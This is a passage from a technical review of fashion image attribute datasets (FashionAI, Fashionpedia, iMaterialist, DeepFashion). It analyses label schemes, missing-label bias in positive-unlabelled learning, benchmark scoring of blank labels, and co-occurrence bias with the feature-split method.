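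Zou and colleagues organise the labels into attribute dimensions, such as *sleeve length*, each with a set of possible attribute values, such as *short sleeves*. Their scheme has 68 dimensions and 245 values. Of these values, 201 describe the garment's design and 44 describe its material, colour and graphics.

The dimensions form a tree. Design divides into regions such as the neck and sleeves, sleeves divide into length and style, and style divides into features such as the shape, cuff and shoulder. An annotator chooses one value in each dimension, and values from different dimensions can combine freely, so the number of designs the scheme can describe is the product of the numbers of values in each dimension. Zou and colleagues give an example in which 23 values in five dimensions describe 960 different sleeves, which would need 960 labels if each kind of sleeve had its own name.

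The tree also has separate dimensions for features that can appear together. The neck has one each for high necks, necklines, collars and lapels, so a blouse can be labeled as having both a V-neckline and a Peter Pan collar.

Zou and colleagues tested the tree structure by training two models on the same 78,379 images. One predicted a single value from all those in eight dimensions, and the other predicted a value for each dimension separately. The second model was more accurate in all eight. This is weak evidence for the tree, because choosing among nine sleeve lengths is easier than choosing among 50-odd values that also include collars and trouser lengths.

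### Finding the pictures

The team searched shopping sites by keyword for examples of each attribute value, and tried to avoid keywords that would skew the examples. The balmain sleeve, for instance, often appears on suits. They left "suit" out of the search because including it would have made nearly all of the examples suits, and a model might have learned to recognise suits instead of sleeves. They then trained a model on the images they had found, tested it on a random sample of other images and revised their standard based on the results.

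This was a sensible precaution, but it can't completely solve the problem. If most Balmain sleeves on sale are on suits, a search for the sleeve alone will return mostly suits. To break the link, the team would have had to search for the sleeve on other garments and for suits with other sleeves.

Some designs were too rare to find by keyword. For these, the team collected a few examples, used a model to search for similar pictures and had people check the results. This search probably favours pictures that resemble the initial examples, so the images of rare designs may be less varied than one would expect from their number.

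### How accurate are FashionAI's labels?

The annotators worked from a written standard with a definition and example pictures for each value. Zou and colleagues first gave crowd workers part of the job and revised the standard in response to their questions and mistakes. Once the workers reached 95% accuracy, the team released the full job. It still checked 20% of the labels for each value, and accepted a batch if more than 97% were correct.

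These percentages are pass marks, and a label counts as correct if it agrees with the project's own experts. They are still more reassuring than the 97.0% that Liu and colleagues reported for DeepFashion's positive labels, because a FashionAI annotator has to choose an answer, which a checker can compare with the picture, whereas the DeepFashion check did not cover missing labels.

An annotator can judge the length of a coat against the body of the person wearing it, but many sellers photograph clothes laid flat. For these pictures, the team defined each length as a proportion of the distance between the armpits. They tested this rule on 510 pairs of pictures, each with a flat and a worn version, and report 95% accuracy.

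Zou and colleagues also compared their labels with DeepFashion's by training a model on each dataset. They chose three attributes defined the same way in both (*sleeveless*, *V-neck* and *shirt collar*) and used the same number of training images per attribute for each model. Half of the 2,522 test images came from each dataset. The model trained on FashionAI was more accurate on all three attributes. This supports the claim that FashionAI's labels are better, although the models were also trained on different photographs, which may account for some of the difference. Even with good labels, models at first did much worse on live shop images.

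### "Maybe" and "invisible"

Zou and colleagues let annotators answer yes (y), maybe (m) or no (n) for every value in a dimension, because some sleeves, for example, end between two of the lengths in the scheme. If annotators had to pick one length, the label would depend on who saw the picture. Discarding these pictures would leave only easy cases in the dataset.

They give the example of a sleeve with the code "nnnnnymnn". Each letter stands for one of the nine sleeve lengths, in a fixed order:

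| Value | Code |
|---|---|
| Invisible | n |
| Sleeveless | n |
| Cap sleeves | n |
| Short sleeves | n |
| Elbow-length | n |
| Three-quarter | y |
| Wrist-length | m |
| Long sleeves | n |
| Extra-long sleeves | n |

So this is a three-quarter sleeve that could reasonably pass as wrist-length. During training, the model receives no penalty for the value marked "m".

Zou and colleagues don't give a formula for this, but a simple version would leave the "maybe" value out of the calculation. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.50 to three-quarter, 0.45 to wrist-length and 0.05 to everything else. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer:

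−ln(0.50) ≈ 0.69

Without the wrist-length value, the penalty falls to

−ln(0.50 / 0.55) ≈ 0.10

Training now barely penalizes the model for splitting its prediction between two defensible answers, but training would still penalize it heavily for choosing *sleeveless*.

Fractal's model recognised 78% of midi skirts and mistook nearly all the rest for neighbouring lengths, calling 8% knee-length and 11% ankle-length. The team tried training separate models for neighbouring lengths and changing the training penalty, but neither solved the problem. They also note that a floor-length skirt can look ankle-length when the wearer sits down. Because each skirt has only one accepted answer, the scores don't show how many of these mistakes were borderline cases.

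Annotators use the "invisible" value for attributes they can't see. Zou and colleagues give the example of a picture in which something hides the ends of a pair of trousers. Without this value, annotators would have to guess, and a model trained on their labels would learn to guess too instead of predicting "invisible".

However, the "invisible" label covers two different situations. Fractal's examples for skirt length include a skirt whose hem is out of view and a picture with no skirt, where the attribute doesn't apply. A shop might ask a seller for another photograph of a skirt with a hidden hem, but it has no reason to ask for the skirt length of a pair of jeans. A model trained on these labels can't distinguish the two cases. It also has to learn one answer for two quite different kinds of picture, which may be why Fractal's model recognised only 86% of the "invisible" cases, compared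 with 94% of short and floor-length skirts.

### The part of FashionAI that Alibaba released

Most of the scheme isn't available to other researchers. The 2018 release had nearly as many images as the dataset in the paper, but it covered only eight of the 68 dimensions. Four of these describe the length of tops and coats, sleeves, skirts and trousers, and the other four describe the design of the neckline, collar, lapel and high neck.

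The public labels therefore don't include colour, fabric or pattern. They don't include sleeve style either, so people outside the project can't use them to check whether the precaution with balmain sleeves worked.

The release's 324,000 images also cover both of the challenge's tasks, landmarks and attributes. Researchers working on attributes have had fewer images to work with. Fractal counted 79,573 training images in the competition. *Fine-Grained Fashion Similarity Learning by Attribute-Specific Embedding Network* (2020) used 180,335 images from the early release. *Attribute-Guided Multi-Level Attention Network for Fine-Grained Fashion Retrieval* (Xiao and Yamasaki, 2023) used the same 180,335 because the full dataset was still unavailable. Alibaba restricted the data to the challenge and related research, and banned commercial use.

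Each of the 180,335 images has a label in only one dimension. A picture labelled for sleeve length may show a clear V-neckline that nobody recorded. This does less harm than a missing label in DeepFashion or iMaterialist, because each dimension's images come in a separate folder. A model learning necklines never uses the sleeve pictures, so it doesn't learn to treat their unlabelled necklines as absent.

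FashionAI's makers thought carefully about attributes that appear together, but its public labels cover only one dimension per picture. A researcher studying bias therefore can't count how often V-necklines appear on sleeveless garments without labelling the images again.

### Fashionpedia and the other iMaterialist

In May 2019 the annotation company Samasource and Cornell Tech announced iMaterialist-Fashion, a dataset of about 50,000 images with labels for 46 garments and garment parts and 92 attributes (Samasource, 2019). It was separate from the iMaterialist dataset of a million pictures from Wish, so a researcher who reports training a model on iMaterialist could mean either one. The 2019 dataset was almost certainly an early version of Jia and colleagues' Fashionpedia, which has the same 46 garments and parts, a similar number of images and 294 attributes. Jia and colleagues also ran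 competitions under the name "imaterialist-fashion" in 2019 and 2020.

Jia and colleagues built their label scheme from academic work, trend forecasters, luxury brands such as Prada, and the websites of large retailers such as Zara and Uniqlo. They then divided the labelling by skill, since outlining a sleeve takes patience but naming its type takes some knowledge of clothes.

The 28 crowd workers who drew the masks had ten days of training that included examples of right and wrong answers. Some had labelled shirts as tops, since "top" covers both shirts and sweaters, and others had trouble telling tassels from fringes. Workers sent any mask they were unsure about to two fashion experts, who made the final decision.

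For the attributes, the team recruited 15 graduate students from a fashion design school. A student saw one mask and one group of attributes at a time, such as the silhouette of a dress, and a second expert checked the answers. Each attribute group went to only one or two students. This should make the labels consistent, but if a student had an unusual idea of what counts as a peplum and the checker didn't object, that idea would affect the peplum labels throughout the dataset.

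Fashionpedia has 16.7 attributes per image, compared with 5.8 in iMaterialist and 3.38 in DeepFashion. Most of the difference comes from labelling several garments and parts in each image. Masks with at least one attribute have 3.7 on average.

### "Not sure" and "not on the list"

The students could also choose "not sure" if the picture didn't let them identify the attribute, or "not on the list" if they saw one that the scheme lacked. Jia and colleagues published how often they did so, as a percentage of all masks with attributes:

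| Group | Attributes | Not sure | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening type | 10 | 32.69% | 3.90% |
| Waistline | 7 | 30.46% | 0.17% |
| Length | 15 | 12.79% | 0.01% |
| Neckline | 25 | 9.57% | 3.38% |
| Nickname | 153 | 9.15% | 12.76% |
| Non-textile type | 14 | 4.90% | 4.07% |
| Finishing and manufacture | 21 | 4.47% | 1.34% |
| Silhouette | 25 | 2.90% | 0.27% |
| Textile pattern | 24 | 2.18% | 5.30% |

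The "not sure" figures show how often an attribute can't be determined from a photograph. The experts couldn't tell how the garment fastened in about a third of cases, often because of the camera angle or another garment in the way, as with a top under a closed jacket. In iMaterialist, a garment like this would have no label. The figures also limit what we can expect from models. If trained people looking at high-resolution pictures can't find the waistline 30% of the time, a model that always gives an answer must sometimes be guessing.

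The share of "not on the list" answers measures gaps in the label scheme. Jia and colleagues take the low percentages as evidence that the scheme is comprehensive. This seems right for length and waistline, but less convincing for nicknames, which are specific names such as *Peter Pan collar*. Nicknames already make up more than half of all the attributes, but in about one case in eight the expert still saw something that wasn't on the list. The figures also depend on what the students could recognise. A student who doesn't know the name of a garment or detail may choose "not sure" or the nearest option on the list, and the gap would then not be counted.

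The experts labelled attributes for only part of each outfit. The scheme has attributes for 13 types of garment and for five of the 19 garment parts: sleeves, necklines, pockets, lapels and collars. Shoes and bags have masks but no attributes, and some attribute fields are empty even on garments that should have attributes.

### One photograph in three label schemes

Suppose a picture shows a woman in a green floral cotton dress with long puff sleeves. She is carrying a nylon jacket, and the picture ends above the hem of the dress.

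In iMaterialist, the picture could have the labels *female*, *dresses*, *green*, *floral*, *cotton* and *nylon*, plus either *long sleeved* or *puff sleeves*. Only one garment can have a category, so the jacket would have none. The labels apply to the whole picture, so nothing connects *nylon* with the jacket. The scheme has no label for the length of the dress, even if the hem is visible.

The public version of FashionAI would have one label for this picture. Depending on the folder, it might be *long sleeves*, or "invisible" for skirt length. There would be no label for the green, the flowers, the cotton or the puffed shape of the sleeves.

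In Fashionpedia, the dress, the jacket and each sleeve would have separate masks, so an expert could record the pattern of the dress and the shape of its sleeves without confusing them with the jacket's. The expert could answer "not sure" for the length. But none of the nine groups is for colour, so the dataset wouldn't record that the dress is green.

| | iMaterialist | FashionAI (public) | Fashionpedia |
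|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Yes | No | No |
| Pattern | Yes | No | Yes |
| Skirt length | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separate attributes for each garment | No | No | Yes |
| Answer for a hidden attribute | None | "Invisible" | "Not sure" |
| Answer for a borderline case | None | "Maybe" | "Not sure" |
| Answer for an attribute outside the scheme | None | None | "Not on the list" |

None of the three has a group for garment size, so a researcher would have to find out from the shop whether the dress came from a plus-size range.

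## What do models learn when labels are missing or defined differently?

A model trained on incomplete labels learns which attributes people tend to record, which can differ a lot from those visible in the picture. Machine-learning researchers call training on such labels learning from positive and unlabelled data. For example, some pictures are labelled *striped*, and the garments in the others may or may not be striped.

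### Why missing labels lower the scores

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out the basic effect. For a picture x, let y = 1 if the garment really is striped and s = 1 if it has a *striped* label. They assume that nobody labels an unstriped garment as striped, and that every striped garment has the same probability c of getting its label, whatever the picture looks like:

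P(s = 1 | x, y = 0) = 0

P(s = 1 | x, y = 1) = c

A picture then has the label only if the garment is striped and someone recorded it, so

P(s = 1 | x) = c × P(y = 1 | x)

The usual training loss is lowest when the model's score equals the share of similar pictures that have the label. A well-fitted model that treats missing labels as absent therefore learns the true probability multiplied by the fraction of true labels that were recorded. If sellers mention stripes for 70% of striped shirts, an obviously striped shirt should score about 0.7. Adding more pictures labelled the same way won't raise this score, because 30% of the striped shirts among them will also count as unstriped.

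False labels would add f × P(y = 0 | x) to the score, where f is the share of unstriped garments labelled as striped. This term is usually very small. According to the DeepFashion team's figures, the dataset has about one false label for every ten images, spread over 1,000 attributes.

Elkan and Noto point out that the order of the pictures doesn't change, since every score shrinks by the same factor. A shop can still sort its pictures from most to least striped. But this only holds within a single attribute. DeepFashion's top-k recall ranks the different attributes of one picture, and each attribute has its own factor c. Suppose sellers mention *floral* 80% of the time and *sleeveless* 20%. A model that is certain a dress is sleeveless, and 50% sure it is floral, would rank *floral* (0.4) above *sleeveless* (0.2).

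Fashion IQ probably inherited this problem, because keeping only the eight highest scores, as Wu and colleagues did, favours attributes that sellers often mention.

Tagging also requires a threshold. *A Unified Model with Structured Output for Fashion Images Classification* (2018), which used products from the online luxury shop Farfetch, accepted an attribute only if its score was above 0.75. The paper acknowledges that labels were missing. If Elkan and Noto's assumptions held exactly, a well-fitted model with this threshold would never tag an attribute that Farfetch recorded for less than three quarters of the products that had it. In iMaterialist, only 46.1% of the training images have a colour label. If black is typical, a black dress would score at most about 0.46 for *black* under the same assumptions, below even a 0.5 threshold.

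Real models may not fit the recorded labels well, however. If the Cornell students' DeepFashion model had accurately learned how likely each label was to be recorded, more than half of its predictions above 0.5 would have matched a recorded label. Only 9% did, so missing labels can't be the model's only problem.

### Two sellers with different habits

Suppose Seller A labels 90% of its striped garments as striped and Seller B labels only 50%. The shop tags a garment if the model's score is at least 0.6.

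| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Recording rate, c | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Score of an obviously striped garment | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| True probability needed for a tag | 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67 | 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 |

A probability can't be 1.2, so the model never tags Seller B's garments. A shopper who filters for stripes will see only Seller A's.

This assumes that the model can distinguish the two sellers' pictures, perhaps by the background or the lighting. If it can't, and each seller supplies half of the striped garments, it learns the average rate of 0.7 and tags clear stripes in both sellers' pictures. Real cases probably fall between these two.

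An ordinary test could easily miss the problem if the test labels have the same gaps. Imagine a test set with 1,000 striped garments from each seller, and two models that make no mistakes on unstriped ones:

| | Tags only Seller A's stripes | Tags all stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with Seller A's labels | 100 | 100 |
| Disagreements with Seller B's labels | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 600 | 600 |

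The perfect model and the one that ignores Seller B have the same accuracy. Measuring recall for each seller would reveal the difference, because the biased model finds none of Seller B's labelled stripes. Precision is no more reliable here than on DeepFashion, because the perfect model would appear to score 90% for Seller A and 50% for Seller B. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) show how to correct such measurements in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, but doing so requires knowing how many of the unlabelled examples are really positive.

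Elkan and Noto correct the scores by dividing them by an estimate of c, the share of positive examples that have labels. Their estimate is the model's average score on labelled examples it hasn't trained on. In a simulation where 20% of the positive examples had labels, they estimated c at 0.193 from only 20 labelled examples.

This would solve the problem in the example if each seller had a separate estimate, but a single estimate for both would only reduce it. The average score over 900 labelled garments from Seller A and 500 from Seller B is about 0.76, which lowers the threshold to 0.6 × 0.76 ≈ 0.45. Seller B's most clearly striped garments now get a tag, but a garment from Seller B needs a true probability of 0.91, compared with about 0.50 for one from Seller A.

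### When labels aren't missing at random

Even a single seller is unlikely to record stripes at a constant rate. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey of the field, describe a more general version in which the recording rate depends on the example:

e(x) = P(s = 1 | x, y = 1)

If some positive examples are more likely to be labelled than others, the model learns e(x) × P(y = 1 | x), where e(x) is the probability that a positive example is labelled, and it can even rank the pictures in the wrong order. In medical records, for example, a recorded diagnosis depends partly on whether the patient went to a doctor, which varies with symptom severity and socioeconomic status. Positive examples that resemble negatives may also be less likely to get a label. A seller might mention bold stripes but not faint pinstripes.

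People also tend to leave out what is typical. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) note in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* that people will mention that a Vespa is yellow, but rarely that a banana is. They compared captions with object labels for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and found that captions mentioned the most under-reported object only about half as often as it appeared. By analogy, sellers may mention a cotton lining more often than the cotton in a T-shirt, although nobody seems to have tested this.

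Misra and colleagues split their model into two parts, one predicting whether something is visible and the other whether a person would mention it. On 1,000 words from COCO captions, mean average precision rose from 34.0 for a strong existing model to 35.1 with the visual part alone and 36.3 with both parts. It makes sense that the combination did best, because the captions served as the correct answers and the combination also predicts what people leave out.

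Recorded labels alone make it hard to separate the chance that an attribute is present from the chance that sellers mention it. A score of 0.45 could mean a 90% chance of stripes that sellers mention half the time, or a 50% chance of stripes that they mention 90% of the time. Bekker and Davis conclude that separating the two requires further assumptions unless researchers understand how the labels came about. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) describes how to check whether a constant rate of mention is plausible, and *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* proposes a weaker assumption for cases where it isn't.

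### Do recording rates differ between groups?

Missing labels create a bias between groups of people if how often labels are recorded depends on who is pictured or who is selling. *Fair-OBNC* (2024), which presents a way to correct labels, calls this group-dependent noise, meaning that the probability of a recorded label differs between groups even when the true label and features are the same. For example, if small sellers described their clothes less fully than large brands, a model could learn to tag the small sellers' clothes less often.

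*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) gives an example in which training on such labels makes a model look fair when it isn't. Fairness methods may not help if they assume the problem is absent. In *Fairness-aware Model-agnostic Positive and Unlabeled Learning*, Wu and He (2022) aim for equal error rates in two groups but assume both groups have the same c. In the example above, using a single estimate of c left Seller B worse off.

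There is plenty of evidence that shops' records are incomplete:

- Cardoso, Daolio and Vargas (2018), in *Product Characterisation towards Personalisation*, found that 70% of the dresses at the online retailer ASOS had no pattern label and 75% had no customer segment, the type of shopper a dress is meant for.
- Farfetch's products had 0.96 attributes each on average, and products in the same category didn't always have labels for the same properties.
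- In a student project for Dick's Sporting Goods, Sathish Kumar and Liu put the retailer's key attributes at about 40% complete.
- Etsy's *Code as Craft* (2026), the marketplace's engineering blog, describes sellers' product details as noisy and inconsistently expressed.

The gaps at ASOS also don't look random. If labels were missing independently, 7.5% of dresses (30% × 25%) would have both a pattern and a customer segment, but only about 5% did. Cardoso and colleagues explain that different divisions of the company record different attributes, and blame some of the inconsistency on the large number of suppliers. However, none of the four sources compares recording rates between sellers.

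The closest evidence on how the people pictured affect a model's output comes from COCO. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) tested whether a captioning system mentioned objects equally often for different groups, after controlling for the objects' size and position. When a dress was present, the system was less likely to mention it in pictures of men, and when a tie was present, it was less likely to mention it in pictures of women. Some of the dresses in the pictures of men were worn by women in the background, which makes leaving them out more reasonable.

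That study looked at up to 500 types of object and found significant differences for 23 by gender and 20 by skin tone. At the 95% level, up to about 25 differences could arise by chance in each comparison, so the totals aren't convincing by themselves. The study also found no significant difference by skin tone in whether captions mentioned people, and for human-written captions the difference was almost zero. More importantly, the results for dresses and ties come from captions a model wrote, so they are at best indirect evidence of what human labellers record.

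Nobody appears to have measured recording rates by seller, skin tone or body size for DeepFashion, iMaterialist or FashionAI. We don't know whether the mechanism creates a bias between groups of people in these datasets, though it is plausible and the mathematics is simple.

ASOS reduced the harm from missing labels by using only products with a recorded value for an attribute when training its model on that attribute. The values for pattern include *plain*, so an empty field means nobody recorded the pattern. Researchers using iMaterialist could also leave out images without a colour label when training a colour model, if they knew which ID numbers stood for colours. This stops a missing label from counting as evidence that the attribute is absent, but the remaining images may still be unrepresentative.

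### How much do blank labels affect a benchmark?

Mitra (2026), in *The MODA General Attribute Suite*, measured how much one benchmark's scores depend on blank labels. Mitra works for Hopit AI, a company that tested its own models in the benchmark and has a commercial interest in the results. To make it harder to adjust predictions afterwards, the procedure fixes a digital fingerprint of each prediction file before anyone opens the labels. The benchmark has four tests and doesn't average them:

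| Test | Size | Measure | Hopit AI's model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single garments from Fashionpedia | 4,688 crops | Micro-F1 | 0.6300 | 0.6245 |
| Catalogue pictures from Shopping100k | 9,995 images | Macro-F1 | 0.8292 | 0.6657 |
| Full-body pictures from DeepFashion-MultiModal | 5,000 images | Macro-F1 | 0.6917 | 0.5943 |
| Product titles and descriptions | 1,071 texts | F1 | 0.8723 | None |

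The Fashionpedia test covers 15 properties of each garment, which makes 70,320 cells to fill in. Of these, 23,234 (33.0%) have a label. The labeled share ranges from 100% for category to 3% for material, and any prediction in an unlabeled cell counts as a false positive.

A blank label may be correct. Fashionpedia's only attribute group named for material covers non-textiles such as leather, so if MODA's material field comes from that group, it should be blank for a cotton shirt. In other cases, the property may be hidden or the annotator may have overlooked it. Jia and colleagues let their experts answer "not sure" or "not on the list", but Mitra notes that the labels don't explicitly record when an attribute is absent.

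Mitra scored the models again using only the cells with labels:

| Model | All cells | Labelled cells only |
|---|---|---|
| Hopit AI's main model | 0.6300 | 0.6764 |
| The same design with another image encoder | 0.6245 | 0.6737 |
| Earlier model trained to fill sparse fields | 0.4111 | 0.6250 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model with no training for the task | 0.1805 | 0.2866 |

The model trained to fill in sparse fields gained 0.214, by far the most. Some of its extra answers may have been correct attributes that the annotators hadn't recorded, and others may have been invented. The test counts both kinds as mistakes, while the second scoring ignores them.

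Hopit AI's main model first predicts which properties apply to a garment and leaves the others blank. When Mitra turned this step off, so that the model predicted a value for every property, micro-F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.27. Measured only on properties that had labels, micro-F1 rose slightly, from 0.676 to 0.702, because a blank is never correct where a label exists.

So most of the score depends on whether the model leaves the right attributes blank. But suppose annotators rarely recorded the fastening on a certain kind of jacket. A model that learned this habit would leave the fastening blank even when the zip was visible, and the test would count the blank as correct. Mitra acknowledges that the test can't distinguish this from a correct judgement that the attribute is absent.

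The full-body test handles absent attributes better because its labels include an explicit "not applicable". Mitra scores it with a three-part method from *Zero-Shot Product Attribute Labeling with Vision-Language Models* (Shukla and Sonalkar, 2026). The method separately scores how well a model decides whether an attribute applies. Hopit AI's model scored 0.664 on that decision, compared with 0.609 for the comparison model.

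The Fashionpedia test is weak evidence about competing products, since both models share Hopit AI's design and training. The lead of 0.0055 is also not robust. On macro-F1, the main model scored 0.6074 and the other 0.6093, and neither this difference nor the one on labelled cells alone is statistically significant. Hopit AI's *MODA_NER(V)*, the model's public description, warns that the micro average hides poor performance on fields such as material, where F1 is only 0.41.

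### When two datasets define a neckline differently

Complete labels can still cause errors if the training and test datasets define them differently. To test this, Mitra ran two systems on 1,110 images from Chen and colleagues' small Clothing Attributes Dataset that Hopit AI hadn't used in development. One system compared each picture with written descriptions of the attributes. The other used classifiers trained on labelled pictures, including a neckline classifier trained on Shopping100k.

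| F1 | Text descriptions | Trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 0.720 | 0.791 |
| Sleeve length | 0.910 | 0.940 |
| Collar | 0.584 | 0.821 |
| Colour | 0.557 | 0.483 |
| Neckline | 0.813 | 0.052 |
| Average | 0.717 | 0.618 |

The trained classifiers did better on three of the five properties but scored lower overall because of the neckline. The test accepted only *V-neck* and *round* as answers, while the neckline classifier predicted *square* for 1,242 of the dataset's 1,856 images. If it had matched the other system's neckline score, the classifiers' average would have been 0.770 and the ranking would have reversed. Leaving out the neckline also reverses the ranking, with the classifiers averaging 0.759 and the other system 0.693. These averages were calculated from the scores above, without rerunning the models.

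Mitra argues that the neckline classifier failed more because its labels were defined differently than because it recognised necklines poorly. This probably doesn't explain the whole failure. The classifier could also output *round* or a low V-neck value, and it seems very unlikely that two thirds of the people in these photographs wore square necklines. In 315 test images, it predicted *square* where the text-based system agreed with the human labellers on *V-neck* or *round*. The change from catalogue pictures to mostly street photographs may also have made it less accurate. The result shows that one badly matched field can decide a ranking, but not how much of the failure came from different definitions and how much from poor recognition.

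Definitions can also affect groups of people differently. *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (2023) found that Visual Genome, a dataset of general photographs, labels some halter swimsuits as neckties because they tie at the neck. A model that applies only the usual meaning of *necktie* would miss these, so it might score worse on pictures of women even if it recognised ordinary ties equally well on everyone. The paper raises this possibility but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

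### Training on two datasets at once

Combining datasets to get more labels worked badly for Hopit AI. Mitra reports that a model trained jointly on two datasets scored 0.5562 on the full-body test, compared with 0.6917 for the company's released model, a difference of 0.1355 (95% interval 0.125 to 0.144). The difference was largest for attributes that apply only to some pictures. The joint model did worse even though its training loss had fallen steadily from 34.0 to 11.4.

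Missing labels could produce this result. Suppose one dataset always records hats, the other never does, and each supplies half of the pictures with hats. If training treats a missing label as "no hat", c falls to 0.5 for a model that can't tell the datasets apart. Mitra doesn't report how the joint training handled missing labels, so this is only a guess.

The comparison also changed both the mix of datasets and whether the image encoder was trained. According to Hopit AI's *MODA_NER(V)* description of the full-body model, the released version was trained with its encoder fixed, so only the classifiers changed, whereas the joint run trained a shared encoder. None of the reported runs trained the encoder on one dataset alone, so some of the loss could come from changing the encoder. Guo and colleagues had better results when they trained on iMaterialist first and another dataset afterwards,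 which avoids mixing two sets of labels in one run.

Mitra deserves credit for reporting this and five other unsuccessful attempts to improve the full-body model. In one of them, adding features from a second encoder raised the score from 0.4534 to 0.4629, but adding random combinations of the original features raised it just as much, so Mitra withdrew the claim that the second encoder helped. An updated version of the paper corrects a mistake in image preparation that had lowered the trained classifiers' average in the neckline comparison from 0.618 to 0.576.

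Outsiders can recompute the main image scores from published prediction files, but not the joint training result or the neckline comparison. All the image tests in the main benchmark rely on the labels that came with each dataset. Hopit AI has selected 1,993 groups of images for independent labelling, which could help show which blanks are correct, but the labelling hasn't started.

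## Do models rely on attributes that usually appear together?

Even complete labels would not tell a model which part of a picture shows which attribute. Suppose trapeze dresses, which hang loosely and widen towards the hem, often have stripes. A model may learn to look for the stripes as well as the shape, and then miss a plain trapeze dress. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) tested DeepFashion for this co-occurrence bias. Its examples include *trapeze* with *striped*, and *bell* (presumably bell sleeves) with *lace*.

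### Measuring the bias

Singh and colleagues first trained a standard classifier on DeepFashion's 250 most frequent attributes, because the others had too few examples. They used 209,222 training images and 40,000 test images. For an attribute b and a companion c, they defined

bias(b, c) = (mean predicted probability of b on images with b and c) / (mean predicted probability of b on images with b but without c)

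Every image in this calculation has the label b, so the ratio should be close to 1 if the companion attribute makes no difference. It was 3.70 for *trapeze* with *striped* and 3.15 for *bell* with *lace*. The measure applies in only one direction, so a high value for *trapeze* with *striped* doesn't mean that the model needs a trapeze shape to recognise stripes.

For each attribute, the team found the companion with the highest ratio, considering only companions present at least about 10% of the time. They kept the 20 pairs with the highest ratios. On the test images, the classifier's top-3 recall for these 20 attributes averaged 17.8% when the companion was present and 4.9% when it was not. The team chose these pairs for their high ratios, so the typical gap among the 250 attributes is probably smaller.

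Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, a replication from Princeton University, list the original results for each pair along with their own image counts. Some of the pairs were:

| Attribute, companion | Test images with / without companion | Recall with companion | Recall without |
|---|---|---|---|
| suede, fringe | 23 / 92 | 65.2% | 12.0% |
| flare, fit | 561 / 103 | 56.0% | 18.4% |
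| boyfriend, distressed | 63 / 215 | 49.2% | 11.6% |
| trapeze, striped | 14 / 127 | 42.9% | 8.7% |
| french, terry | 178 / 121 | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| bell, lace | 32 / 92 | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| retro, chiffon | 26 / 224 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*Suede*, *flare*, *boyfriend* and *trapeze* account for 63% of the total gap. Five of the 20 attributes, including *retro*, had a recall of zero with or without the companion.

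The trapeze result comes from 6 correct answers on 14 images with stripes and 11 on 127 images without. The 95% interval for accuracy on the striped images is about 21% to 67%, so the gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

*Bell* is a strange choice of example, because the classifier found it slightly less often with lace (1 image in 32) than without (5 in 92). The difference is small, but it doesn't show that the classifier needed lace. A few very high scores can raise an average probability, whereas top-3 recall depends on whether *bell* is among the three highest-scoring attributes, and on a lace garment, *lace* itself may take one of those places.

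Singh and colleagues write that *trapeze* "strongly co-occurs" with *striped*, but the replication's counts make this doubtful. Only 51 of the 582 trapeze images in the training set (9%) are labeled *striped*, and only 167 of the 716 bell images (23%) are labeled *lace*. In 17 of the 20 pairs, most images of the attribute lack the companion's label. Stripes can still be a useful clue if trapeze dresses are more common among striped clothes than among others. But the gap can't be mainly due to a shortage of examples without stripes.

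### The feature-split method

Singh and colleagues wanted the model to recognise an attribute on its own without losing the help that a companion gives when it is there. Their feature-split method works as follows:

1. Start from the trained classifier, which turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, called features, and gives every attribute a weight for each feature.
2. Divide the features into two halves, x₁ and x₂, with weights W₁ and W₂. An attribute's score is still W₁·x₁ + W₂·x₂.
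3. When a training image has the attribute without its companion, replace x₂ with its average over the last ten batches of images, and don't let this image change W₂. The model then has to learn about an unstriped trapeze dress through the first half.
4. Train both halves as usual on all other images.
5. Use both halves when testing.

The method also gives extra weight to images without the companion, on the assumption that they are rare. The weight is

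α = √(training images with the companion / training images without it)

This makes sense for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, which Singh and colleagues also tested. Its training set has 2,180 images of skis with a person and 29 of skis alone, so α ≈ 8.7. For *trapeze*, however, α = √(51 / 531) ≈ 0.31, which would make the unstriped images count for less. Singh and colleagues set a minimum α of 5 for DeepFashion, and Kim and colleagues found that α fell below this for all 20 pairs. Every image without the companion therefore counted five times, however common such images were.

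With feature-split, average recall rose to 20.1% when the companion attribute was present and 9.2% when it was absent. Recall for *trapeze* without *striped* rose from 8.7% to 29.9%, and for *bell* without *lace* from 5.4% to 22.8%. Average recall without the companion nearly doubled, but the gap between recall with and without it shrank only from 12.9 to 10.9 percentage points.

### The Princeton replication

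Kim and colleagues also found this gap when they rewrote the code from the paper and emails with its authors, without access to the original. With the original settings, their standard classifier had a recall of 19.2% when the companion attribute was present and 5.6% when it was absent. Better settings raised these figures to 22.8% and 7.0%.

The list of pairs was much less stable. Kim and colleagues reported that 10 of their 20 most biased pairs differed from the original ones, even though they had cleaned their list at the original team's suggestion. The original team had cleaned its DeepFashion pairs by hand, which makes its list hard to reproduce. *Trapeze* is missing from the new list, and *bell* is paired with *sleeve*. Other pairs are *york* with *city* and *la* with *muscle*, which look like fragments of slogans or product names. These differences affect the individual examples more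 than the average, since recall on the replication's own pairs was 18.4% with the companion attribute and 6.3% without it.

Kim and colleagues also compared feature-split with simpler methods, using the original pairs:

| Method | Recall with companion | Recall without |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 22.8% | 7.0% |
| Feature-split | 27.1% | 12.2% |
| Ten times the weight for images without the companion | 43.6% | 29.5% |
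| Remove training images that have both attributes | 13.0% | 5.6% |

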